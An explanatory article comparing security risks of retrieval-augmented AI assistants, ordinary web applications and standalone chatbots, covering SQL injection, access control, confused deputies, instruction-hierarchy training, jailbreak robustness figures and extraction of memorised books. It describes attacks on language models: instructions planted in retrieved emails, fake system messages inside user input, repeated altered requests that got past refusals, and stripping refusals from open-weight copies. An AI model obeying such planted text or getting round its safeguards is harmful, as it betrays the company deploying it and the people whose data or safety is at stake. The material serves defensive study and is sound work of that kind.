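# Security risks of standalone language models, web applications and retrieval-augmented systems compared

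## How a language model answers from a document store

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program answers a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The facts a language model learns during training were hard to correct or extend afterwards, and still are. Their system worked around this limit by keeping a copy of Wikipedia separate from the model. Replacing that copy with a newer one updated what the system could answer, with no further training.

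Companies also use retrieval to supply a model with their own policies, contracts and correspondence, which are not in the public text it learned from. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites reports that enterprise use of RAG rose from 31% in 2023 to above 50% in 2024.

A retrieval-augmented system combines a store of records, as in an ordinary web application, with a language model, as in a plain chatbot. It shares some security weaknesses with each, and others arise only from the combination. Telling them apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how the system gets from a question to an answer.

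### What the model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. OpenAI's guide *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI estimates that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the answer is complete. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write this as a product. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, then

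p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Text from the developer, the user and, in a RAG system, the document store goes into the same input x. The model can tell them apart only if x also contains tokens that mark which text came from which source.

The input and the answer must fit together in the context window, the single sequence that the model can take into account. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, the window includes every message, every document, the answer, and the system prompt, which is the text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. Windows have grown to a million tokens in Anthropic's current models. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which 922,000, or roughly 690,000 words, can be input.

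A small firm could fit its whole handbook into such a window and skip the search, but most archives are larger. Filling the window is expensive. OpenAI's list price doubles for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, so sending 922,000 tokens of fresh input costs about $18 per question. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Developers therefore still search first and give the model only a small amount of text.

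### The company assistant

A company might give its staff an assistant that answers everyday questions from three sources. For each source, the group that can write to it differs from the group allowed to read it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy pages | A few editors in the personnel and legal departments | All staff |
| Personnel files | Personnel officers, and line managers who add appraisals | Personnel officers, the employee concerned and that employee's manager |
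| Supplier emails | Anyone in the world who writes to the purchasing address | The purchasing department |

The emails differ from the other documents in the store because they can come from outside the company. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) classes the sources of a document store as internal, authenticated or open, and puts untrusted outside suppliers in the open class with the internet. Using only internal sources reduces the likelihood of four of the 41 risks in its catalogue. The company loses that advantage if it includes even one mailbox, however carefully its editors guard the policy pages.

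### From document to answer

In the first step, acquisition, a program copies pages, files and emails into the document store and extracts their plain text. Engineers usually treat acquisition and the cleaning and indexing that follow as one job, but Nouyep and colleagues treat acquisition separately because it is the only part that takes in material directly from outsiders.

Next the software cuts each document into chunks, the passages that it will index and retrieve. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Developers have since relied largely on rules of thumb for chunking. Bennani and Moslonka (2026) tested these rules in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, using chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. They recommend 150 to 300 tokens, with cuts only between sentences. Many developers let neighbouring chunks overlap so that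 no idea is lost where the text is cut. In their tests, an overlap of 20% made the index a quarter larger with no measurable benefit.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The index stores these embeddings so that a program can quickly find the ones nearest to the question's embedding, usually by an approximate method that avoids comparing the question with every chunk.

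When an employee asks something, the same kind of model embeds the question, and the search compares the two lists. The common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the inner product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question "How much parental leave can I take?" has the embedding (4, 3, 0), whose length is 5.

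| Chunk | Embedding d | Length of d | q · d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page on parental leave | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Note on a colleague's leave, from a personnel file | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Supplier email about holiday deliveries | (0, 6, 8) | 10 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Policy page on travel expenses | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |

Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. With k = 2, the model receives the right policy page and a note about a colleague's leave. The scores measure resemblance and don't depend on who is asking, so keeping the note out requires a separate authorisation filter, which limits the search to documents the asking employee may read. The choice of similarity measure also affects which chunks the model receives. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the inner product without dividing by length, and on that measure the supplier's email (18)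 pushes the personnel note (16) out of the top two.

Lexical search, an alternative to embeddings, looks for the words themselves. It uses either a scoring formula such as BM25, which gives rare words more weight, or grep, a plain pattern-matching tool. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes search by embeddings as the default in most RAG systems and compares it with grep on 116 questions about long conversation histories. When the search results went straight into the context window, grep gave more accurate answers with every combination of model and surrounding software. The smallest difference was 76.7% against 75.0%, and the largest was 86.2% against 62.9%. When the software wrote the results to a file that the model had to open, embeddings gave more accurate answers in five of ten combinations. It is still unclear which method is better for company archives,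 because the results were mixed and came from chat histories.

The same paper describes a bigger change, from a fixed search to one that the model directs. In the fixed design, the software searches once and passes the top k chunks to the model. In the newer design, the model writes its own search terms, reads the results and decides whether to search again. A hostile document retrieved in the first search can therefore influence the next search as well as the answer.

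Assembling the prompt is the simplest step. Lewis and colleagues joined the retrieved text to the question, and Arzanipour and colleagues likewise write the augmented query q′ as the pair (q, D_q), where D_q is the set of retrieved documents. A present-day prompt also includes the system prompt and perhaps some labels. Instead of fixing k, Bennani and Moslonka add retrieved text in order of rank up to a fixed token limit. With the small model they used, answer quality was steady up to about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text and had dropped by 4 to 5% at 10,000. They expect the drop to come at a different point in other models.

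Finally, the model answers, drawing on both the chunks and its training. Developers often tell it to use only the chunks, but that instruction is more text in the same window, and the model may follow it imperfectly. Lewis and colleagues gave no such instruction, and on one set of questions their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Drawing on training helped there, but it also means that a fluent reply from the company assistant is not proof that the answer came from a policy page.

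### Trust boundaries in three systems

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party with less authority to a component with more. The company could have handled the parental-leave question with a staff portal that has a search form and a database, a chatbot with no documents (a standalone model), or the RAG assistant, and each of these has different trust boundaries.

| What crosses | Web application with a database | Standalone model | RAG system |
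|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | Form values enter a database query | The message enters the context window | The question enters the search and the context window |
| Other people's text, on its way into storage | Records that other users save | Nothing | Documents, including supplier emails |
| Stored text, on its way out of storage | Records enter a web page that a browser interprets | Nothing | Chunks enter the prompt |
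| The result | The page reaches the user's browser | The answer reaches the user | The answer reaches the user, a browser or another program |

Web developers have known about the risk in the first row for decades. Ward and Harguess describe an online pizza-ordering system that failed to check its input, which allowed an attacker to insert commands in SQL, the language of database queries. A standalone model has a similar problem because the user's message goes into the same context window as the developer's instructions.

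Nouyep and colleagues identify two boundaries as essential for RAG, shown in the two middle rows. The first is where documents, which an outsider may have written, enter the store and stay there. The second is where retrieved chunks enter the prompt and can steer the answer.

In the company's case, a stranger crosses the first boundary by sending an email. Ward and Harguess distinguish outsiders, who have to find a way in, from insiders, who already have access and can skip the first five stages of an attack in their model, including reconnaissance. They also describe a well-meaning employee who unknowingly uploads a bad document. The supplier mailbox blurs the distinction between outsiders and insiders because it gives an outsider nearly the same write access as an insider. Researchers have studied attacks on this boundary far more than defences of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented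 Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by planting content before any search takes place, but only four of the defence papers put their main control at that point.

At the second boundary, text that had no effect in storage becomes part of the sequence the model uses to predict its next token. If the supplier's email contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it, which is indirect prompt injection. The assistant's search account can read all three sources, which most employees cannot, so the assistant can also become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

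The resulting harm falls into one of the three categories that security engineers use for any system. A breach of confidentiality discloses information, such as the colleague's personnel note. A breach of integrity alters information, as when the assistant gives a false leave entitlement because somebody planted a false page. A breach of availability denies service, as when planted documents make the assistant refuse questions it should answer. Nouyep and colleagues assign 20 of their 41 risks to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and one to availability, and the other three span more than one category. They drew the catalogue from 43 publications, so the figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study and are weak evidence of how often companies suffer each kind of harm.

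### Which risks belong to retrieval

Xu and colleagues' rule for deciding which papers count as work on RAG security also works as a general test. A risk belongs to retrieval if stored content carries the threat, if the store creates an entry point that prompt-only use lacks, or if the store materially increases the threat's persistence, transferability or reach. The supplier's email with the planted instruction meets all three conditions. Direct prompt injection, for example when an employee types a message that gets the assistant to ignore its system prompt, meets none. The survey excludes such attacks, along with models reproducing text memorised in training.

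The test compares RAG with a model that reads only its prompt, not with a web application, so faults that an ordinary search box would share also pass. The leaked personnel note passes because it is stored content, but a plain search page over the same index, with the same missing filter, would have shown the employee the same note.

Two hypothetical changes help identify where each risk comes from. In the first, the company removes the document store. In the second, it keeps the store but replaces the model with a page of search results. Direct prompt injection would remain after the first change but not the second, so it comes with the model. Exposure of the personnel note would remain after the second but not the first. It is an old access-control fault, which the model may make worse by including the note in a summary. Retrieval creates the risk from the planted instruction, which would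 not remain after either change. Without the store, the instruction never reaches the model, and without the model, it is a sentence in an email that no software acts on.

Retrieval increases the risk from a false policy page, the simplest case of store poisoning, but does not create it. The risk would disappear without the document store, but without the model the page would still mislead people who found it by searching. Those people would at least see the page, perhaps with its author and date, whereas the assistant may restate the falsehood in its own words as company policy.

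The counterfactuals do not always give a clear answer. Without the store, an employee may still paste the supplier's email, including its planted instruction, into a standalone chatbot to get a summary. With the store, nobody has to paste anything, because a single indexed email can turn up for any employee whose search reaches it and whose question resembles it, for as long as it stays in the index. The store adds persistence and reach, but the word "materially" in the test sets no threshold for either, so two careful assessors could classify the same weakness differently.

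The classification still matters when a company decides where to direct its effort. Xu and colleagues accept that general defences for language models, such as detectors for injected prompts, can reduce the damage once a hostile chunk has reached the model. But those defences alone do not keep a false page out of the store, stop an attacker from manipulating the search or prevent the extraction of private documents. The company needs controls on the store and the search for that.

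## Injection and access-control flaws in ordinary web applications

Several of the controls a document store needs come from ordinary web development. The company's staff portal has a search form and a database but no language model, and it faces two old problems. A user's input can change the command a program runs, and a user can request records they have no right to see. Developers have dependable remedies for both problems, although each remedy has gaps.

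### How input becomes part of a query

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes free guidance on web security, starts with a program that looks up an account balance. The program joins a fixed piece of SQL to whatever the user typed as a customer name. With the quotation marks that SQL needs around text, the query for a customer called Tom is:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

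The database receives all of this as one string. Before anything runs, its parser splits the string into a column to return, a table to read, and one condition, which compares `user_name` with a piece of text. The parser uses the quotation marks to find where that text begins and ends. If the customer name contains a quotation mark, the text ends early and the parser reads the rest of the input as SQL. An attacker can use this to add OR and a second condition that is true of every row.

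| Customer | Condition the developer wrote | Condition after the injection |
|---|---|---|
| tom | true | true OR true = true |
| anna | false | false OR true = true |
| omar | false | false OR true = true |

The program should return one balance and instead returns all three. The database has worked correctly throughout, because the altered query is valid SQL.

A parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement, puts a placeholder where the name belongs:

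`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program sends this text first, and the database parses it into a structure with one condition and one slot for a value. The program then sends the customer name separately. Because parsing has already finished, a quotation mark in the name can't close a string and change the query. The database looks for a customer whose name matches the whole hostile string and finds no match.

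The protection depends on that order. According to *[BEE-2012] SQL Injection and Prepared Statements*, some database drivers only imitate it, including some configurations of the web language PHP. They escape the value (mark special characters so that they count as ordinary text), insert it into the query themselves and send the database a complete string, so the query is only as safe as the escaping. OWASP strongly discourages escaping as a main defence because the rules differ between databases and escaping is not guaranteed to stop every injection.

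### What a parameter cannot hold

A parameter can hold only a value. Table names, column names and the sort order are part of the query's structure, which the database parses before it fills in any values. If the portal lets staff sort a list of colleagues by name, department or start date, the developer cannot use a placeholder for the column name.

For these cases OWASP recommends an allow-list. The program matches the user's choice to one of a few column names written in its own code and rejects anything else. For the sort direction, it can convert the input to a yes or no that selects "ascending" or "descending". For a form with many optional filters, the program can add a clause for each filter in use, provided that it uses fixed text for each clause and passes every value as a parameter.

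Developers also limit the damage from a mistake by giving each application's database account only the permissions it needs. An account used to look up leave balances does not need permission to delete records or read salaries. OWASP suggests using database views, which expose only selected parts of a table.

### Text that takes effect later

In second-order SQL injection, a program stores hostile input safely but later uses it unsafely in a query. The course notes *Second-order SQLi* explain that this often happens when developers know about SQL injection and take care when they first store the input.

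A case from March 2026 combines this mistake with the limit on column names. Admidio, an open-source program for managing users, let any logged-in user design a list by choosing its columns, sort order and filters. GitLab's *GHSA-3x67-4c2c-w45m* (2026) describes how Admidio saved these choices safely with prepared statements, but then read them back and pasted them into a new query to display the list. A user who had saved SQL in place of a column name could then read, change or delete anything in the database. OSV's *CVE-2026-32813* (2026) lists the severity as 8.0 out of 10.

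Miggo's *CVE-2026-32813* reports that the patch restricts column names to an allow-list and checks the sort order, which keeps hostile values out of the database. In general, checking values only when users save them misses any saved before the check existed, so a careful developer also checks them when building the query.

Stored cross-site scripting (XSS) follows the same pattern, with a browser in place of the database. Someone saves a comment that contains HTML markup for a script, which is harmless text while it sits in the database. When a colleague opens the page, the portal copies the comment into the page's HTML, and the browser cannot distinguish the portal's markup from the commenter's. It runs the script with the colleague's access to the portal, so the script can read whatever the colleague can and send requests in the colleague's name. Vaadata's *Second Order Attacks Exploitations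 and Security Best Practices* adds that the text may surface in a different application, such as a back-office system. That system's developers may know nothing about the original form.

The remedy is to escape the text on output, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as text instead of interpreting as markup. This works better than cleaning the text when it arrives, because the right treatment depends on where the text will appear. The same comment needs different escaping in the body of a page and inside a script.

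### A changed record number

Suppose an employee opens her own personnel record on the portal and notices that the web address ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees a colleague's record. The portal uses a parameterised query, and 1042 is a valid record number, so the defences against injection do not block the request. The portal checked that she had logged in but did not check whether she was allowed to read that record.

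This is broken access control. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog summary of OWASP's guidance, gives the same example with an account number and adds two others. In one, the attacker guesses the address of an administrator's page. In the other, a script in the browser hides the page from ordinary users, but the server sends it to anyone who requests it directly.

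The server therefore has to check every request against the user's rights, and it has to take the user's identity from the login session, not from a part of the request that the user can edit. For the personnel files, the query could include the rule itself:

`SELECT * FROM personnel_files WHERE record_id = ? AND (employee_id = ? OR manager_id = ?)`

The program puts the logged-in user's identity in both of the last two slots. A request for record 1042 now returns nothing unless that user is the employee concerned or the employee's manager. Personnel officers need a separate rule. Access to everything else should be denied by default, so that a page without a rule is unavailable instead of public.

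No software library can supply ready-made rules for who may see what, because they depend on how the company works, so access control often needs custom code. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, written by a professional security tester, contrasts this with SQL injection and XSS, which modern web frameworks prevent so well that developers almost have to make an effort to introduce them. Testers also need documents and interviews to learn the access rules, since a page that shows a colleague's record looks the same whether or not the viewer is authorized to see it.

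### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program checks its own permissions instead of the user's. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls a nearly true story, from his time at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run. The operating system let the compiler write to a protected system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

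The same directory held the billing records. A customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The customer had no right to write to it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, and the compiler had write access so that it could record statistics.

Hardy considers the obvious fix, checking the file name, but rejects it. Customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, and some might be entitled to write to the system directory. That directory also held other sensitive files, so a list of forbidden names would need updating whenever somebody added another. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the system, and no way to specify which it was using.

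Tymshare next added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications needed more than two, and the command did not cover permissions for things other than files. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The system would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. The customer would supply one for the debugging output, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not supply one for that file.

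Hardy says that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He was an architect at the company behind one of them, KeyKOS, and he gives no measurements, so this claim is less well supported than his diagnosis of the compiler. Interest in capabilities has revived, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes them for AI agents that act on the web.

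*CWE-441*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains, defines the problem as a program passing on a request without preserving its origin, so that the request appears to be the program's own. One of its examples is a chip on which a component forwards requests to protected memory. If the component also forwards the original requester's identity, the memory can reject unauthorized requests. This remedy differs from capabilities and is easier to add to a system that already has access lists, but every component along the way must pass on the identity correctly.

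MITRE also notes that most attacks, including SQL injection, could be described as confused-deputy attacks, because the vulnerable program already has the authority that the attacker exploits. A term this broad does not help in choosing a remedy. For example, query placeholders prevent SQL injection but would not have prevented the confused-deputy problem at Tymshare, where a user could make a compiler overwrite a billing file.

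Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a common modern case. Suppose the portal fetches a preview of any web address that an employee enters. If she enters the address of an internal payroll server that her own computer cannot reach, the firewall lets the request through because it comes from the portal. On a rented cloud server, the target may be the metadata service, an internal address from which the machine gets its access keys. A guide for developers also titled *CWE-441* lists the theft of those keys as a risk and recommends authorising the true caller. Developers can also restrict the portal to an allow-list of destinations.

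### What the prevalence figures show

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), usually called the OWASP Top 10, ranks broken access control first, as it did in 2021, and now includes SSRF in that category. Injection, which covers SQL injection and XSS, dropped from third to fifth.

Twelve named organisations and several anonymous donors contributed test results for over 2.8 million applications to OWASP. For each weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested and how many had it at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. OWASP grouped the weaknesses into categories and also considered how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage follows. It chose eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners.

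According to OWASP, on average 3.73% of the tested applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses under broken access control. This figure appears to be the average of 40 separate rates, one per weakness, rather than the share of applications with at least one weakness. The blog summary, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, gives an average of 3.74% and a highest rate of 20.15%. If testers had looked for all 40 weaknesses in the same applications, at least 20.15% would have had some access-control fault. The average doesn't rule out any higher share, because 40 rates averaging 3.74% add up to about 150%.

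Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP's statement that every application tested had some form of broken access control. This is probably a wording error. The 100% in OWASP's score table is the highest coverage, meaning the share of applications tested for a weakness rather than the share found to have it. In the previous edition, OWASP's *A03:2021* (2021) correctly described its 94% coverage figure for injection as the share of applications tested for it.

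The list is also not ordered by frequency, since cryptographic failures, in fourth place, have a higher average (3.80%) than broken access control. Injection and the categories on either side of it in 2021 kept their relative order but all dropped because misconfiguration and supply-chain failures moved past them, so injection's fall does not prove that it has become rarer. NVISO's point about frameworks is better evidence of a decline, though it rests on professional experience rather than a count.

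MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) orders these flaws differently from OWASP, with XSS first, SQL injection second and missing authorisation fourth. Gaining access by changing a record number, which MITRE lists under a more technical name, is 24th. MITRE worked from 39,080 published vulnerability records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), whereas OWASP's contributors tested applications. MITRE also ranks individual weaknesses, so access control is split across several entries that OWASP combines.

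Both lists are good evidence that these faults remain widespread, but neither gives the probability that a particular company's portal has one. The tested applications are not a random sample, and OWASP acknowledges that its data largely reflect what testers can automate. The data therefore probably undercount access-control faults, since automated tools rarely have information about who is supposed to see a record.

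### What the remedies depend on

Parameterised queries work because SQL has a formal grammar that lets the parser reserve places where only a value may go. HTML escaping also depends on a grammar. A prompt has no such places, which is partly why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection.

Access checks depend on knowing who made the request. The portal can identify the requester from the login session, and the RAG assistant can support the same check if it passes the employee's identity to the search. If it searches with its own account instead, it has the same flaw as the compiler. Requesters are harder to track once the chunks are in the prompt, because an instruction in a supplier's email comes from someone other than the employee or the developer.

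The checks also give the same result every time for the same user, record and rules. A developer can write a test that logs in as one employee, requests another's record and expects a refusal, then rerun it after every code change. If the rule is wrong, it will be wrong consistently, and somebody can find and correct the error. A model that has refused a hundred such requests may grant the next one, because its answers depend on probabilities that a small change in wording can shift. A developer can still test an authorisation filter on the document store in the same way, because the filter is ordinary code that runs before the model receives any text.

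## What can go wrong when a model reads only its prompt

If the company switches off the assistant's document store and keeps only the chatbot, the model reads only the company's system prompt and the employee's messages. A search can no longer return the wrong record, but the model still has no parser to separate the system prompt from the messages and has to tell them apart itself.

### One sequence with labels

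Chat software puts a role marker before each part of the model's input. The marker is one or a few tokens that label the text as coming from the system, the user or the model. The model processes markers, instructions and messages in the same calculation, and any token in the window can shift the probabilities for the next token. A marker therefore does not fix the structure in advance, as a placeholder in a parameterised query does. It affects the answer only because training rewarded the model for giving the text after one marker precedence over the text after another.

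The labels are also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn a few fixed roles, and all instructions within one type of message rank equally. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into her message and asks for a summary, a command in the email has the same rank as her own request.

Users can also imitate messages of higher rank. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that puts a fake system message inside the user's message. A chat service can remove genuine marker tokens from what users type, but it can't remove every sentence that reads like an instruction from the developer.

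### Training a model to rank instructions

The main attempt to make up for the missing boundary is instruction-hierarchy training, which Guo and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, trace to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI ranks its own system-level instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool such as a search engine returns. The team states the rule in terms of sets of acceptable answers. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

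Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the company allows only questions about employment and an employee asks in French about her leave, some answers satisfy both the rule and her request, and the model should give one of them. If she asks for a football forecast, no answer satisfies both, and the model should ignore the request. But the model does not work out which answers satisfy both, because training only makes answers that fit the rule more probable. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the resulting boundary brittle, because a model can internally give the user's request more weight than the system prompt.

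Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on artificial conflicts between instructions. Each task has a high-ranking instruction (such as a ban on revealing a PIN), a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeyed the high-ranking instruction. A second model writes an attack to fill the space, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. GPT-5-Mini then answers several times, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass the check.

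Some of the tasks are harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and refusing them counts as a failure. A model trained without these tasks resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% compared with 94.1%), but its score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Training on the full set of tasks raised average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a harder test, 127 paid attackers refined their messages by trial and error. The bounty for breaking a given combination of model and task was usually $510. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%. These tasks came from the same families as the training data, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

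*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations from several companies. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, and Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), did so 60.4% of the time. On 99 shared scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain rule to 93.2% when the rule included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

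Some failures in this benchmark occur without a hostile user. In one scenario, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Compliance was slightly lower with indirect requests like this (83.1%) than when users asked directly for the forbidden thing (85.8%). The models passed 96.6% of the tests that had no conflict, so a few of the failures are probably ordinary mistakes.

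### Who attacks and who is harmed

The weaknesses of a standalone model differ in whom they harm and for how long.

| Threat | Usual attacker | Who is harmed | What is at stake | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company running the chatbot | Its control over what the chatbot does | Until the conversation ends |
| Jailbreaking | The user | People the user goes on to harm | Help with weapons, hacking or other prohibited acts | The technique works until the provider blocks it |
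| System-prompt extraction | The user | The company running the chatbot | Confidential instructions, and any secrets among them | Until the company replaces what leaked |
| Recall of training data | The user | Authors, and people the training text describes | Copyright and privacy | As long as the model stays in use |
| Confident error | Nobody | The user, and anyone her decision affects | Decisions based on a false answer | Until somebody notices |

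An employee might use direct prompt injection to get the personnel chatbot to do her daughter's homework, or to write something offensive under the company's logo. The company pays for the computing and may be embarrassed if she publishes the result. A colleague who opens a new conversation is unaffected, because it starts with the original system prompt.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to violate safety policies, such as a ban on helping to make weapons. The model's provider sets most of those policies and trains them into the model, so a model can be jailbroken even if it has no system prompt. The two attacks overlap when the safety policy is in the system prompt. In tests of that case, Guo and colleagues' training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

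### How hard jailbreaking is now

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to break the second's.

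Companies protect some subjects better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably safer. In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to the effort each company puts into its defences.

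*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026. It combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into complete jailbreaks and tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these five areas.

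| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 combinations guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Finding no successful attacks is a real but limited achievement. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could work. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. One method they left out is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

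Providers can at least patch a model that runs on their own servers. Users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove the trained refusals from their own copies and switch off any separate filter, and the developer cannot patch those copies.

### Getting the system prompt out

System prompt extraction is a special case of direct prompt injection in which the user tries to read the developer's instructions. On attacks from Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game, GPT-5-Mini upheld the developer's instructions in 76% of cases before Guo and colleagues trained it and 91% afterwards. McCauley and colleagues tested whether models follow rules against disclosing information, and the scores they highlight range from 56.0% for Qwen 3 235B to 99.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Both models have open weights, so open weights alone do not imply poor secrecy.

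High scores offer less protection than they seem to, because a user can keep trying. Guo and colleagues' paid attackers succeeded in only 0.4% of their attempts on the trained model, but they made about 52 attempts per task and succeeded in 11.7% of the tasks. If an attacker is after a secret, one success is enough to expose it, and closing the conversation does not undo the leak.

### Recall of training data

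*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: memorisation, in which a model stores a passage in some form in its parameters, and extraction, in which the model reproduces that passage in its output. A short match is weak evidence of either, since the phrase may be common or the prompt may have contained it. Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words.

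*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading shorter matches can be. The test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages in its training data and for about 1.84% of comparable passages that were not in the training data. Roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text.

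Memorised text can also be practically impossible to extract. The same team found that a 50-token passage from a book can show signs of memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B even when the model would produce it only about once in 10²⁷ attempts.

Some text is much easier to get. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

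| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training ended, and the attempt failed at the first step, as expected. They used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. All four companies have since released newer models, and these results do not show how much of a book those models would reproduce.

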